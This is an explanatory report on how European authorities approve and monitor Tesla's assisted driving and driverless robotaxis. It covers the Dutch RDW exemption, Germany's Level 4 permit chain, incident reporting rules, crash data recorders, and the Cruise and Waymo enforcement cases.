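Tesla's system works on city streets as well as motorways, and drivers can take their hands off the wheel. Tesla sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. Jakobi (2026) explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla needed the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the general vehicle approval regulation because the system does not fully comply with Regulation 171.

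Tesla applied to the Dutch authority, RDW, for approval. The regulation's chapter on *New technologies or new concepts* requires the application to explain which rules the system cannot meet and why, and to include test results that prove equal safety. RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. Heise online's *Tesla FSD in the EU* reported a target of February 2026, but RDW did not grant provisional approval for the Netherlands until 10 April.

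Other countries could then accept the approval by notifying RDW in writing. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by 12 June, according to ETSC's *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026). The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD* notes that Slovenia did not test the system itself. By early December about twelve countries allowed the system, and Italy was the largest. These acceptances gave Tesla more customers but added little evidence, since most of it comes from the one Dutch assessment.

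EU-wide approval needs a Commission decision, which the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles votes on. The committee ended its May meeting without a vote so that national authorities could study the Dutch file, according to electrive's *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain* (2026). EU countries did not vote in October either, and the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

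Tesla changed the system in the meantime. Drivers could originally set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which meant 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street and a braking distance 2.25 times as long. The maximum is now 10%, and it resets to zero whenever the car starts. The driver must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier. Even the smaller margin appears to need the exemption, because Regulation 171 bans preset margins. The Dutch submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, but everyone involved still considered further technical changes necessary, according to a Commission letter that Jakobi describes.

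### The vote on 15 December

Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 4 December, France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour of Tesla's assisted driving system. He had refused the system in July, according to Loupia (2026) in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*, and in September France said it would run its own tests. His ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring in France and a quick response to French drivers' feedback, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

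French support helps the proposal a great deal, but the result was still open as of 5 December. Germany had not accepted the Dutch approval by 2 December. Germany, Spain and Poland together have about 38% of the EU's population, so if they and one other country withheld their support, the proposal would fall short of the 65% population threshold even with French and Italian votes.

Claims Journal reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. Under Article 39 this would take some time, because the provisional approval ends six months after the Commission adopts a formal refusal. Cars built under the provisional approval before then could still be sold in the countries that had accepted it. Article 39 leaves unclear what happens to owners who received the system through a software update. A vote that falls short of the required majority is not itself a formal refusal, so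 the Commission might return with an amended proposal.

### What RDW knows and what its critics ask

In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, RDW supports its approval with more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe by Tesla's test vehicles with the system, and compared them with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

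RDW concluded that the system is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". It had earlier called the system safer. The later, weaker claim is closer to what Article 39 requires. RDW credits strict driver monitoring in both statements, but the Volvo experiment shows that a driver can satisfy such monitoring and still fail to act.

The test distance is also too short to measure crash risk. If drivers of similar cars have 0.3 injury crashes per million km, a rough figure for Europe, they would average about half a crash over the 1.8 million km tested. A test fleet with no crashes could therefore still be several times as dangerous. The data are useful for showing how often drivers had to correct the car, but the people in test vehicles were probably more alert than an owner will be after six months of uneventful commuting.

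RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". At the same assumed rate, ordinary drivers would have had about seven injury crashes over that distance, so a record of none would be good evidence. However, RDW does not define "relevant", and it is unclear whether the 24 million km include driving with the system switched off. The average is only 600 km per car in roughly ten weeks, about a quarter of normal driving, which suggests that RDW counted only the distance with the system on or that many owners joined late. Outsiders cannot check either point because RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish.

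The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked ministers in June for evidence that the system brings a benefit and creates no new risks. It says independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. Asking for a benefit goes further than the legal test, because Article 39 requires only equal safety. Whether the system creates new risks is central to that test, and only Tesla and RDW have the data to answer this question. ETSC also objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-free driving on city streets across Europe based on one national approval.

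EVMagz, citing Reuters, reports that Swedish, Finnish, Danish and Norwegian officials questioned the name "Full Self-Driving", the handling of speed limits and the system's behaviour on icy roads. Denmark nevertheless accepted the approval, and Norway has no vote because it is not an EU member. Tesla has dealt with the concern about the name and partly with the one about speed limits. RDW does not say whether the extreme weather it mentions included ice.

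ETSC also points to the United States, where NHTSA is investigating whether the American version of Tesla's system runs red lights and, separately, whether it fails to warn drivers when it should. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* cites a finding of 31 March by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American crash investigator, as a reason to postpone the vote. That finding concerned Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-off motorway system. The board had been investigating two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, killing three people. NHTSA's file on BlueCruise describes a cruise control designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, in order to avoid false alarms. Drivers who do not know this may wait for the car to brake instead of braking themselves.

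RDW replies that the European and American versions of Tesla's software are not comparable. This is a fair reply to the red-light cases, because a different version may handle junctions differently. It is a much weaker one to concerns about driver attention, because European drivers can come to trust a reliable system just as American drivers do. BlueCruise is already in use on European motorways, where no equivalent of the NTSB investigates its crashes.

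### How an exemption changes the general rule

Under Article 40, a yes vote affects more than one carmaker. Once the Commission authorises an exemption, it must "immediately take the necessary steps" to adapt the rules that the new technology could not meet. If the obstacle is a UN regulation, the Commission must propose an amendment in Geneva. When the amended rule is in place, any restrictions on the exemption, such as a cap on the number of cars, end. The approval has to last at least 36 months, so there may be hundreds of thousands of these cars on the road by the time the negotiations end. Rival carmakers will want the same permission.

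Ford also got BlueCruise, its hands-off motorway driving system, approved through an Article 39 exemption. Since September 2025, Regulation 171 has allowed any maker to apply for approval of hands-off motorway driving. Makers could push for that change without an exemption, so it is hard to say how much Ford's case contributed.

The rule is already being loosened further. In June 2026 the governments in WP.29 adopted another series of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Norway had warned that the draft, by allowing more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and did not correct safety problems, according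 to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. This reply did not answer China's question, and the GRVA chair invited all delegations to send safety data.

A separate May 2026 proposal would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads, which have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). Tesla's system already goes beyond this by working on ordinary city streets.

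Under Article 40, the Commission does not have to copy Tesla's design into the general rule. It could propose hands-off driving in cities with shorter warning times, or only for systems that meet a measured standard of driver attention. Other countries in WP.29 can also vote against the amendment. The committee would have more influence if it attached such conditions to the exemption, because they would then be the starting point for the negotiations.

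### Data that would settle the dispute

Countries accepted the Dutch approval at different times, so researchers could compare how the crash rate of the same Tesla models changed after the system arrived with the rate in countries that did not yet have it. Insurers' claims would cover all driving, whether the system was on or off. This would be better than comparing crashes per kilometre with the system on and off, which would repeat the road-mix mistake in carmakers' own safety claims. However, the measured effect would shrink if drivers rarely used the system. If it raised crash risk by 20% but drove only a quarter of the distance, the total would rise by 5%.

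Even a perfectly matched comparison needs a lot of driving. At 0.3 injury crashes per million km, each group would need to drive about 80 million km to give a good chance of detecting a doubling of the risk. The Dutch fleet would cover that distance in about eight months at its early pace. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 1.4 billion km per group, or more than eleven years at the same pace. Europe could therefore detect a large increase in risk soon, but detecting a smaller one would take a long time unless many countries pooled their data.

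The cars' records could show problems earlier. Tesla can count attention warnings and forced stops per 1,000 km, and how often drivers braked or steered at the last moment to avoid a crash. If drivers become complacent, warnings and late interventions should rise the longer they own the car, a trend the test drivers' data would not show. RDW has for now raised Tesla's mandatory reporting from yearly to monthly, so it could publish these totals without revealing how the software works.

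Regulation 171 counts a crash as safety-critical only if the system is on at impact and either someone needs medical help or an airbag deploys, so a crash just after the driver switches the system off would not count. The American reporting order includes crashes in which the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Using the same window in Europe would include crashes in which the driver realised too late that they had to take over.

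## Getting permission to run driverless vehicles on public roads

A carmaker can sell a type-approved robotaxi throughout the EU, but the buyer may run it without a driver only where national law allows it. Germany and France were the first European countries to pass such laws. In April 2026, almost five years after Germany's law took effect, no vehicle in the country held the Level 4 licence the law created. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports this based on information from the KBA, Germany's federal motor transport authority.

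### Germany's chain of permits

Germany's Act on autonomous driving took effect on 28 July 2021, according to the law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, aimed to move from trials to regular operation, at first only in defined areas. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr), sets out the procedure for approving and operating these vehicles.

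First, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) licenses the vehicle. The manufacturer's test cases must be suitable for showing that the car is safer than cars driven by people. Next, the keeper, the firm that holds and uses the car, draws an operating area on a digital map and asks the responsible state authority to approve it. On federal motorways, the federal motorway company decides. Finally, the registration office enters the approved area in the car's papers. A firm that carries paying passengers also needs a passenger transport permit, which requires it to have its seat in Germany.

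The ordinance does not change EU type-approval law, but its rules on operating areas and registration mention only the KBA's licence and foreign permits that the KBA has declared equivalent. An operator with an EU-approved car should ask the KBA in writing which document the state authority will accept.

The state authority approves an area if it meets four conditions:

- The car can handle the driving there by itself, according to its licence.
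- The roads meet the technical requirements in that licence.
- The service does not disrupt traffic or put people at significantly more risk than ordinary local traffic does.
- No other public interest, such as protection from noise, stands in the way.

Whether a car meets the third condition depends on where it drives. A car with the same crash rate everywhere could meet it on a dangerous main road but fail it in a quiet residential district, where ordinary traffic rarely hurts anyone.

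The authority must consult the municipality but does not need its consent. It can add conditions at any time, including an initial ban on carrying passengers or goods. If an area crosses a state border, for example between Mannheim and Ludwigshafen, each state decides for its own side after consulting the other. The transport ministry published an assessment guide in 2024 to make these decisions more uniform, but the guide is only a recommendation.

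The authority must revoke its approval if the car drives itself outside the approved area. The approval does not entitle the operator to unchanged roads, so the operator bears the risk that a street closes.

### What the keeper has to do every day

Each day before the car enters service, the keeper must have someone test-drive it and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, safety electronics and sensors. The car needs a full inspection every 90 days and the official roadworthiness test every six months, whereas ordinary private cars in Germany take that test every two years. The people responsible need training from the manufacturer and either a master mechanic's certificate or an engineering or technician's qualification with three years' experience.

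For 100 cars, this means 36,500 daily checks and about 400 full inspections a year. If a daily check takes 20 minutes, the fleet needs 33 hours of skilled work every day before it carries anyone. A village shuttle service with three vehicles needs only an hour a day, but it still has to find and pay someone with the qualification.

The digital industry association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), calls the fixed 90-day interval disproportionate because the cars constantly monitor themselves and already undergo regular inspections. It also considers the daily test drive unnecessary. Its objection to the interval is a good one, because a robotaxi that drives 60,000 km a year covers about 15,000 km in 90 days, while a shuttle may cover a tenth of that. A limit in kilometres would make more sense. The case against all physical checks is weaker, because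 self-diagnosis can find a dead camera but may miss a cut in the side of a tyre.

### The technical supervisor

German law replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving from a distance and approve manoeuvres, but does not steer. If a lorry blocks a narrow street and the only way past is across a solid line, the car stops at the safest place it can find, turns on its hazard lights, sends the supervisor data about the scene and proposes a way round. The supervisor can approve this or choose another manoeuvre, but the car must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people. Germany has allowed remote driving since 2025 under a separate ordinance.

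The car must also stop if it loses the radio link to the supervisor. The keeper has to prove that the supervisor can reach the car at all times throughout the area, so the area may have to exclude a tunnel without mobile coverage.

The supervisor needs an engineering or technician's qualification, the manufacturer's training, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and a clean enough record. Companies told the research institute Fraunhofer IAO in 2024 that such requirements were too high. The supervisor can reduce the burden by using assistants, who need only three years' work experience in transport or the vehicle trade. Assistants must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test with simulated breakdowns. That test is probably a better guide than a mechanical engineering degree to how someone will handle an ambulance behind a stopped robotaxi.

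The ordinance sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, so the operator has to justify the ratio it chooses. The ratio alone is poor evidence that supervision is adequate. Suppose 100 cars each need help once every two hours, and each case takes two minutes on average. If the requests come at random, the standard formula for telephone queues shows that about 30% of the cars that need help have to wait when three people are on duty, and about 3% when five are. But if a power cut stopped all 100 cars at once, as happened to many Waymos in San Francisco, five people would need 40 minutes to help them all.

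An authority should ask how often the cars request help, how long each request takes to resolve, and what happens when all the cars request help at once. The operator should have measured the frequency and duration of requests in its trials. To handle simultaneous requests, it needs staff it can call in, or a way for the cars to clear a junction before they stop.

### Emergencies, roadworks, stranded cars and disabled passengers

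German rules require the car to recognise emergency vehicles, police signals, roadworks and temporary lane markings. The manufacturer must also give emergency crews a safe and visible way to shut down the automated driving, and keep them supplied with instructions. The operator should add a telephone line that a person answers at once. It should also practise with the local fire brigade, because crews will not read the instructions for the first time at a burning car.

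If roadworks mean that the roads temporarily don't meet the car's requirements, the authority can suspend the approval unless the operator proves that the service is still safe. An application should name the person who checks the city's list of planned works each day and closes the affected streets to the cars.

When a car has stopped itself, the supervisor must find out why before letting it continue. After a technical defect, a person must drive the car until someone has repaired it. A car that endangers or obstructs traffic must leave the road immediately, and the investigation follows later. If the car has no driver's seat, a person can steer it by remote control at walking pace, but only from within 6 m. The operator therefore needs recovery staff near the cars as well as supervisors at screens. The ordinance sets no deadline in minutes, so a city could ask for one, such as 20 minutes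 in 95% of cases.

A taxi driver also puts out the ramp, secures the wheelchair and helps a blind passenger find the car. The ordinance's rules for keepers and supervisors do not assign these tasks to anyone. The Act requires that passengers can switch off the automated driving at any time, so an operator should show that wheelchair users can reach this control and blind passengers can use it. British law is more explicit about accessibility. A minister deciding whether to permit a pilot must consider whether it will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, and the operator must publish reports on what it does for them.

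### How other countries decide

In France, the organiser of the service, usually the public transport authority, decides whether to launch it. Botsch and Huber describe this as self-certification, though French rules also require an opinion from an accredited independent assessor. The organiser knows the streets and answers to local voters. But it has often spent years preparing the project and may find it hard to say no, which makes the assessor's opinion important.

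Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator oversees trips that have no responsible person on board. Until the full regime starts, the government can permit pilot services that the public can book and that have no safety driver. A taxi-like pilot also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, and the government must consult any emergency services it considers likely to be substantially affected.

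| Country | Who decides on a launch | What the law allows | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | State authority, after the KBA has licensed the vehicle | Regular Level 4 service in approved areas | No licensed Level 4 vehicle by late April |
| France | Organiser of the service | Passenger services under a 2021 decree, freight under one of 2024 | Legal basis complete |
| Spain | Traffic directorate (DGT), for tests | Tests under permit; a royal decree would allow permanent operation | Decree still pending in June |
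| Italy | Transport ministry, for tests | Tests of Levels 3 and 4 under a 2018 decree | No rules for commercial Level 4 service |
| Croatia | Croatian authorities | Passenger rides with nobody at the wheel | Verne's service in Zagreb |
| Britain | Government, with local consent for taxi-like pilots | Pilots without a safety driver | Full regime planned for the second half of 2027 |

When Botsch and Huber revised their study in June, they still described the Spanish decree as expected in 2026, and it is unclear whether it has taken effect since. Operators should plan for a test permit in Spain until the decree appears in the official gazette.

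### Four places and their permits

Verne's robotaxis in Zagreb have gone furthest. A city that wants to copy Verne's gradual move to driverless rides should ask the Croatian authorities what the company had to prove before each stage, because the order of the stages alone gives little information about the standard Verne had to meet.

Uber has started a robotaxi pilot in Munich, Autohaus reported on 18 November 2026. Unless its cars have obtained a full licence since April, they need a test permit from the KBA. Such a permit normally lasts up to four years, with two-year extensions, and requires a technical supervisor who is physically present. As with any test fleet, the pilot's record will therefore be one of supervised driving, though the ride may feel close to that of a driverless taxi.

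Madrid is in a similar position. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) describes a wave of approvals that came faster than expected, but without the new decree, an automated vehicle in Madrid can hold only a test permit. The article counts both Tesla's system, which a driver must supervise, and driverless lorries that connect Lidl warehouses. Only the lorries show that authorities are willing to let vehicles run without a driver.

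German public transport has the longest experience with automated vehicles but has made the least progress towards regular service. About 15 projects were running automated buses and shuttles in German cities in spring 2026. A project in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim ended early that year after 58 months, with a final report. The KBA had by then approved roughly 250 test vehicles for Levels 3 and 4, but no company had turned a Level 4 pilot into regular operation.

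Companies blame the rules, especially the lack of common international ones, which they say prevents them from selling enough vehicles. But technology that isn't ready would explain the figures just as well. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many firms applied for the full licence and why they failed or gave up. The KBA could publish this without revealing any firm's software.

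### Across the Rhine from Strasbourg to Kehl

Suppose a robotaxi service in Strasbourg wants to carry passengers across the bridge to the station in Kehl, Germany. The car has an EU type-approval, and the organiser in Strasbourg has approved the launch.

1. The operator checks whether the type-approval certificate lists Germany among the countries whose traffic rules the manufacturer assessed. If not, the manufacturer has more work to do before anyone applies for anything.
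2. The keeper asks the KBA to recognise the French permission as equivalent. The KBA can do this if the foreign authority applied an equivalent standard and the permit describes the kind of area the car can handle. A launch decision by a transport organiser may not count as an authority's permit at all, so this step could fail on a definition.
3. The responsible authority in Baden-Württemberg approves the German part of the area after consulting Kehl. German law makes no exception for cars with foreign number plates.
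4. The operator shows that its supervisors meet the German requirements. The ordinance does not fix where they must sit, so they could perhaps stay in Strasbourg.
5. If the service also sells rides that begin in Kehl, it probably needs a German passenger transport permit and therefore a German seat.

Even if the first four steps succeed, the car cannot cross unless the two approved areas meet exactly. German law requires it to stop safely at the edge of its area, which could be the middle of the bridge. Until everything is in place, the operator can put a driver in the car for the German part, if the car has a driver's seat. The EU rules require the car to be standing still when it switches to manual driving, so the operator also needs somewhere to stop on the French side.

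Approving the streets in Kehl is hard to avoid because nobody in Strasbourg has examined them, but there is much less reason to repeat the checks on the car and the supervisors.

### What the testbed declaration changes

In June 2026 France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries signed a joint declaration to coordinate tests of autonomous vehicles across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). In 2024 the German supplier Continental complained about the obstacles to moving test cars between EU countries, and suggested that governments recognise each other's test permits as a quick remedy.

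A declaration of this kind does not change national law. A test car from Munich still needs whatever permit Austrian or Italian law requires, and a German test permit still requires a supervisor on site. The declaration concerns tests, so it does not allow the Strasbourg service to sell rides in Kehl or lift the EU's limit on the number of vehicles. It could still help if the signatories use it to agree on one application form, one set of test data and a deadline for answers. The number of permits granted under it in the next year or two will be a better measure of its success than the number of signatures.

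### One European permit or local control

Botsch and Huber suggest an EU agency, similar to the one for railways, that would set common criteria for operating areas, standardise safety cases, help countries recognise each other's permits and collect crash data. Bitkom also wants common rules, including for technical supervision. The main argument is cost, since each additional country now brings new forms, different staff requirements and another interpretation of the same evidence. An agency would also notice if the same fault appeared once in each of five countries, a pattern that no national authority would recognise.

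The argument for local control is that streets differ. Several experts whom Botsch and Huber interviewed want national authorities to keep approving specific areas and uses. City officials know where children cross and when the market closes a street, and they have to respond when a driverless vehicle blocks a junction. A single agency's mistake would also apply everywhere at once.

The railway comparison supports dividing the work between an EU agency and national authorities. Since 2019 the EU's railway agency has authorised trains and certified operators that work in more than one country, while a firm operating in only one can still apply to its national authority. But trains run on managed tracks closed to other traffic, so an EU agency for robotaxis could not judge a street in Kehl in the same way.

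An agency could judge the parts of an operation that stay the same between countries, such as the operator's control centre, staff training and instructions for fire crews. Suppose an operator wants to serve ten cities in five countries, and needs one national check per country and one local approval per city. That takes 15 decisions today, and would take 11 if an agency did the national checks once. The saving is modest, but the national checks are the decisions most likely to contradict each other. Cities would still decide on local approvals, ideally by a deadline.

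Such a permit would need new EU legislation, because the member states are responsible for traffic law. An agency that only published guidance would be easier to create but would probably achieve little. Germany's assessment guide for its own states is only guidance, and the Fraunhofer study from the year the guide appeared found that companies feared procedures would differ between states.

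## Monitoring vehicles in service and acting when they fail

Once a driverless service is running, the authority sorts the manufacturer's reports and asks for the data behind the serious ones. If necessary, it restricts the service and later decides when to lift the restriction. European rules cover the reports in detail but give much less guidance on the other steps. California has had to restrict robotaxis several times, and its experience shows where the difficulties are.

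### What manufacturers must report, and how fast

For Level 4 vehicles, the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires immediate notice of any "critical occurrence". This is a collision with the system engaged in which someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds "a certain threshold". The regulation gives no figure for that threshold. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the American rules, which come from the Standing General Order.

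| Deadline | EU, Level 4 vehicles | United States |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Critical occurrences | None |
| Five days | None | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user; for automated systems, also a towed vehicle |
| About a month | Driving outside the ODD, failing to reach a safe stop, fixing a serious new safety problem | Automated systems only: other crashes with property damage, for example above $1,000 |
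| A year | All of these plus user errors, lost connections, cyberattacks, repairs and calls for remote help, as totals per hour or kilometre | None |

The European list includes failures that hurt nobody, and its yearly totals let an authority calculate rates. The American order covers only crashes and does not require mileage data, but it also applies to vehicles with driver assistance, and NHTSA publishes the reports. European reports go to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities (which check products already on sale) and the Commission. The regulation does not mention the city or state office that approved the operating area, so that office should require copies of the reports as a condition of its permission.

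Read literally, the European definition excludes crashes that happen just after the system switches off, as UN Regulation 171 does for driver assistance. NHTSA's 30-second window includes them. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai, whose software now drives the robotaxis in Zagreb, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Because of a rounding error, the software had wrongly detected that the car was out of place, so the system shut down and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The EU's rule that fully automated cars switch to manual driving only at a standstill would not prevent this, because a fault can shut the system down at any speed.

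The American order has gaps too. Since 2025, a driver-assistance crash that only requires a tow truck no longer needs a report. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, called this change a step backwards. The order also depends on an approval that NHTSA must renew every three years. The last one dated from March 2023, and NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* requested its reinstatement in May 2026.

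Governments are still working out the details of reporting under UN Regulation 185. Britain asked in September what a manufacturer must report after a minimal-risk stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission has proposed a clarification that would let manufacturers choose how abrupt a change of speed makes a crash critical for buses and heavier lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Germany has made a proposal on notifying other countries of incidents with Level 3 cars, which the UN working party GRVA has discussed but not settled, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DETA incident notifications to Contracting Parties*.

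### Sorting the reports

NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated systems and 3,700 on driver assistance, a total of about 25 a day. A European authority will receive far fewer at first, but it also needs a way to decide which ones to read closely.

Injury in one incident is a poor guide to the risk from the rest of the fleet. Suppose a lorry runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, and the passenger needs treatment for a sore neck. This is a critical occurrence, and the manufacturer must report it at once. Another robotaxi drives between traffic cones into a closed lane and touches nothing. The manufacturer may have a month to report this, and needs to do so only if the closed lane lies outside the ODD. But every car with the same software could do the same thing the next night, when there may be workers in the lane. The authority should therefore assess whether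 the cause of each reported incident could recur in the rest of the fleet, and how bad the result could be.

Monitoring also needs sources that the manufacturer does not control. Before San Francisco's robotaxi services expanded, the city collected emergency calls about stalled cars, which had blocked lanes for minutes to hours. It believed the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most happened late at night when few people were around to notice them. Since January 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

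### Two recorders and one crash

After a serious report, investigators examine the car's records. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, and a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs when the system was driving and when it tried to hand over control. An EDR typically records only crashes severe enough to deploy airbags, so it may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a study by the British research company TRL for the UK government.

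| | EDR | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | A hard impact | Switching the system on or off, a takeover request, an emergency or minimal-risk manoeuvre, a collision, a severe fault |
| What it stores | Speed, braking and other vehicle data, from about five seconds before the impact | The time and type of each event; under Regulation 185, also detailed data and images around a trigger |
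| How long | Indefinitely after an airbag crash, because the memory locks; a later event can overwrite a milder one | Depends on national law; in Germany six months, or three years after a crash |
| Who may read it | In the EU, national authorities, for crash research and analysis, without data that identify the car or its owner | Depends on national law; in Germany, traffic authorities and people who need it for a claim |

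Suppose a Level 3 car is approaching roadworks on a motorway at 108 km/h. The system asks the driver to take over. She takes the wheel six seconds later, which switches the system off, and 2.5 seconds after that the car hits a parked works van at 78 km/h.

The EDR shows a steady 108 km/h and braking only in the last 1.2 seconds. The takeover request came 8.5 seconds before the impact, too early for the EDR to record. On this evidence, the driver seems not to have been paying attention.

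The DSSAD shows that the system was driving until about 2.5 seconds before the crash, when the van was 70 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 64 m to stop from that speed, so she would have had to brake within 0.2 seconds of taking the wheel to stop in time. Together, the two records therefore make the main question why the system was still heading for the van at full speed, rather than how she braked.

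A small clock error could change the answer. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 motorway systems, allows the DSSAD's time stamps to be wrong by up to a second. If she took control one second earlier than recorded, the van was 100 m away and she had 1.2 seconds to react, which is just about enough for an alert driver. An investigator would need to match the two recorders' clocks before drawing a conclusion.

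A correction to the draft of Regulation 185, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, makes images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. Images would show when the van came into view, but not what the software identified it as. The manufacturer may have the only copy of those identification data. End-to-end networks may keep no such record, a problem for crash investigations that Japan has raised in the UN expert group.

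A new UN group on event data recorders (EDRs) first met on 30 November 2026. The Netherlands wants it to write requirements for automated vehicles, make recorders respond to milder impacts and help the data survive a fire. GRVA has scheduled the next two steps of the EDR work for March 2027 and November 2028, so the first cars approved under Regulation 185 will probably have the current type of recorder.

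### Cruise and the paused video

In August 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, won approval to run a paid service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, could at the time only suspend or revoke them. It chose to negotiate instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

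On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 m. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car was pulling over to the roadside. This minimal-risk manoeuvre is sensible when nobody is under the car, but it was dangerous here because the pedestrian was.

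Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash but allegedly paused it before the car dragged the pedestrian. The DMV took away the company's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled its software, but it never regained permission to carry passengers without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA, which had also received incomplete crash reports, fined Cruise $1.5 million. The agency could demand information, penalise the company and press for a recall, but it had no operating permit to withdraw.

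The DMV erred by relying on a presentation by the company it was investigating. Under the Commission's regulation, authorities may request the data behind a report, but the manufacturer only "should" tell them about any processing beforehand. A European authority would do better to ask for the complete recording as a file, from well before the first contact until someone removes the car. The same risk exists in Europe. ETSC (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data on its assisted driving system to European regulators.

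### Waymo and the construction zones

On 11 and 19 April 2026, in six separate events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The software had sometimes failed to recognise the zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of it.

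Waymo stopped freeway operations on 19 May. It publicly mentioned construction zones but no specific incident, and said it was working on "recent technical learnings" (SFist, 2026). On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, its sixth recall according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Earlier recalls concerned stopped school buses, low-speed collisions with gates and chains, and flooded roads. In the flood case, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected water it might not be able to cross and carried on at a lower speed, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

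Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June. Passenger rides on freeways resumed gradually from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

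California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

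The DMV could issue such a targeted order because of rules it had adopted in April 2026, which let it limit the number of cars, the area, the type of road or the hours, or require a person on board. Under the old rules it could only have shut down the whole service or done nothing. However, its order applied only in California, and the wider halt was Waymo's own decision. NHTSA had received the recall report in June, but it does not have to approve a remedy before the cars return to the road.

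The November incidents show that the remedy was incomplete. How much it helped is unclear, because the thirteen known entries before the update and the three after it cannot be compared without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. The DMV did not need that figure to act, because a car driving at speed through a lane where people are working can kill several of them, and the manufacturer had already had one chance to fix the problem.

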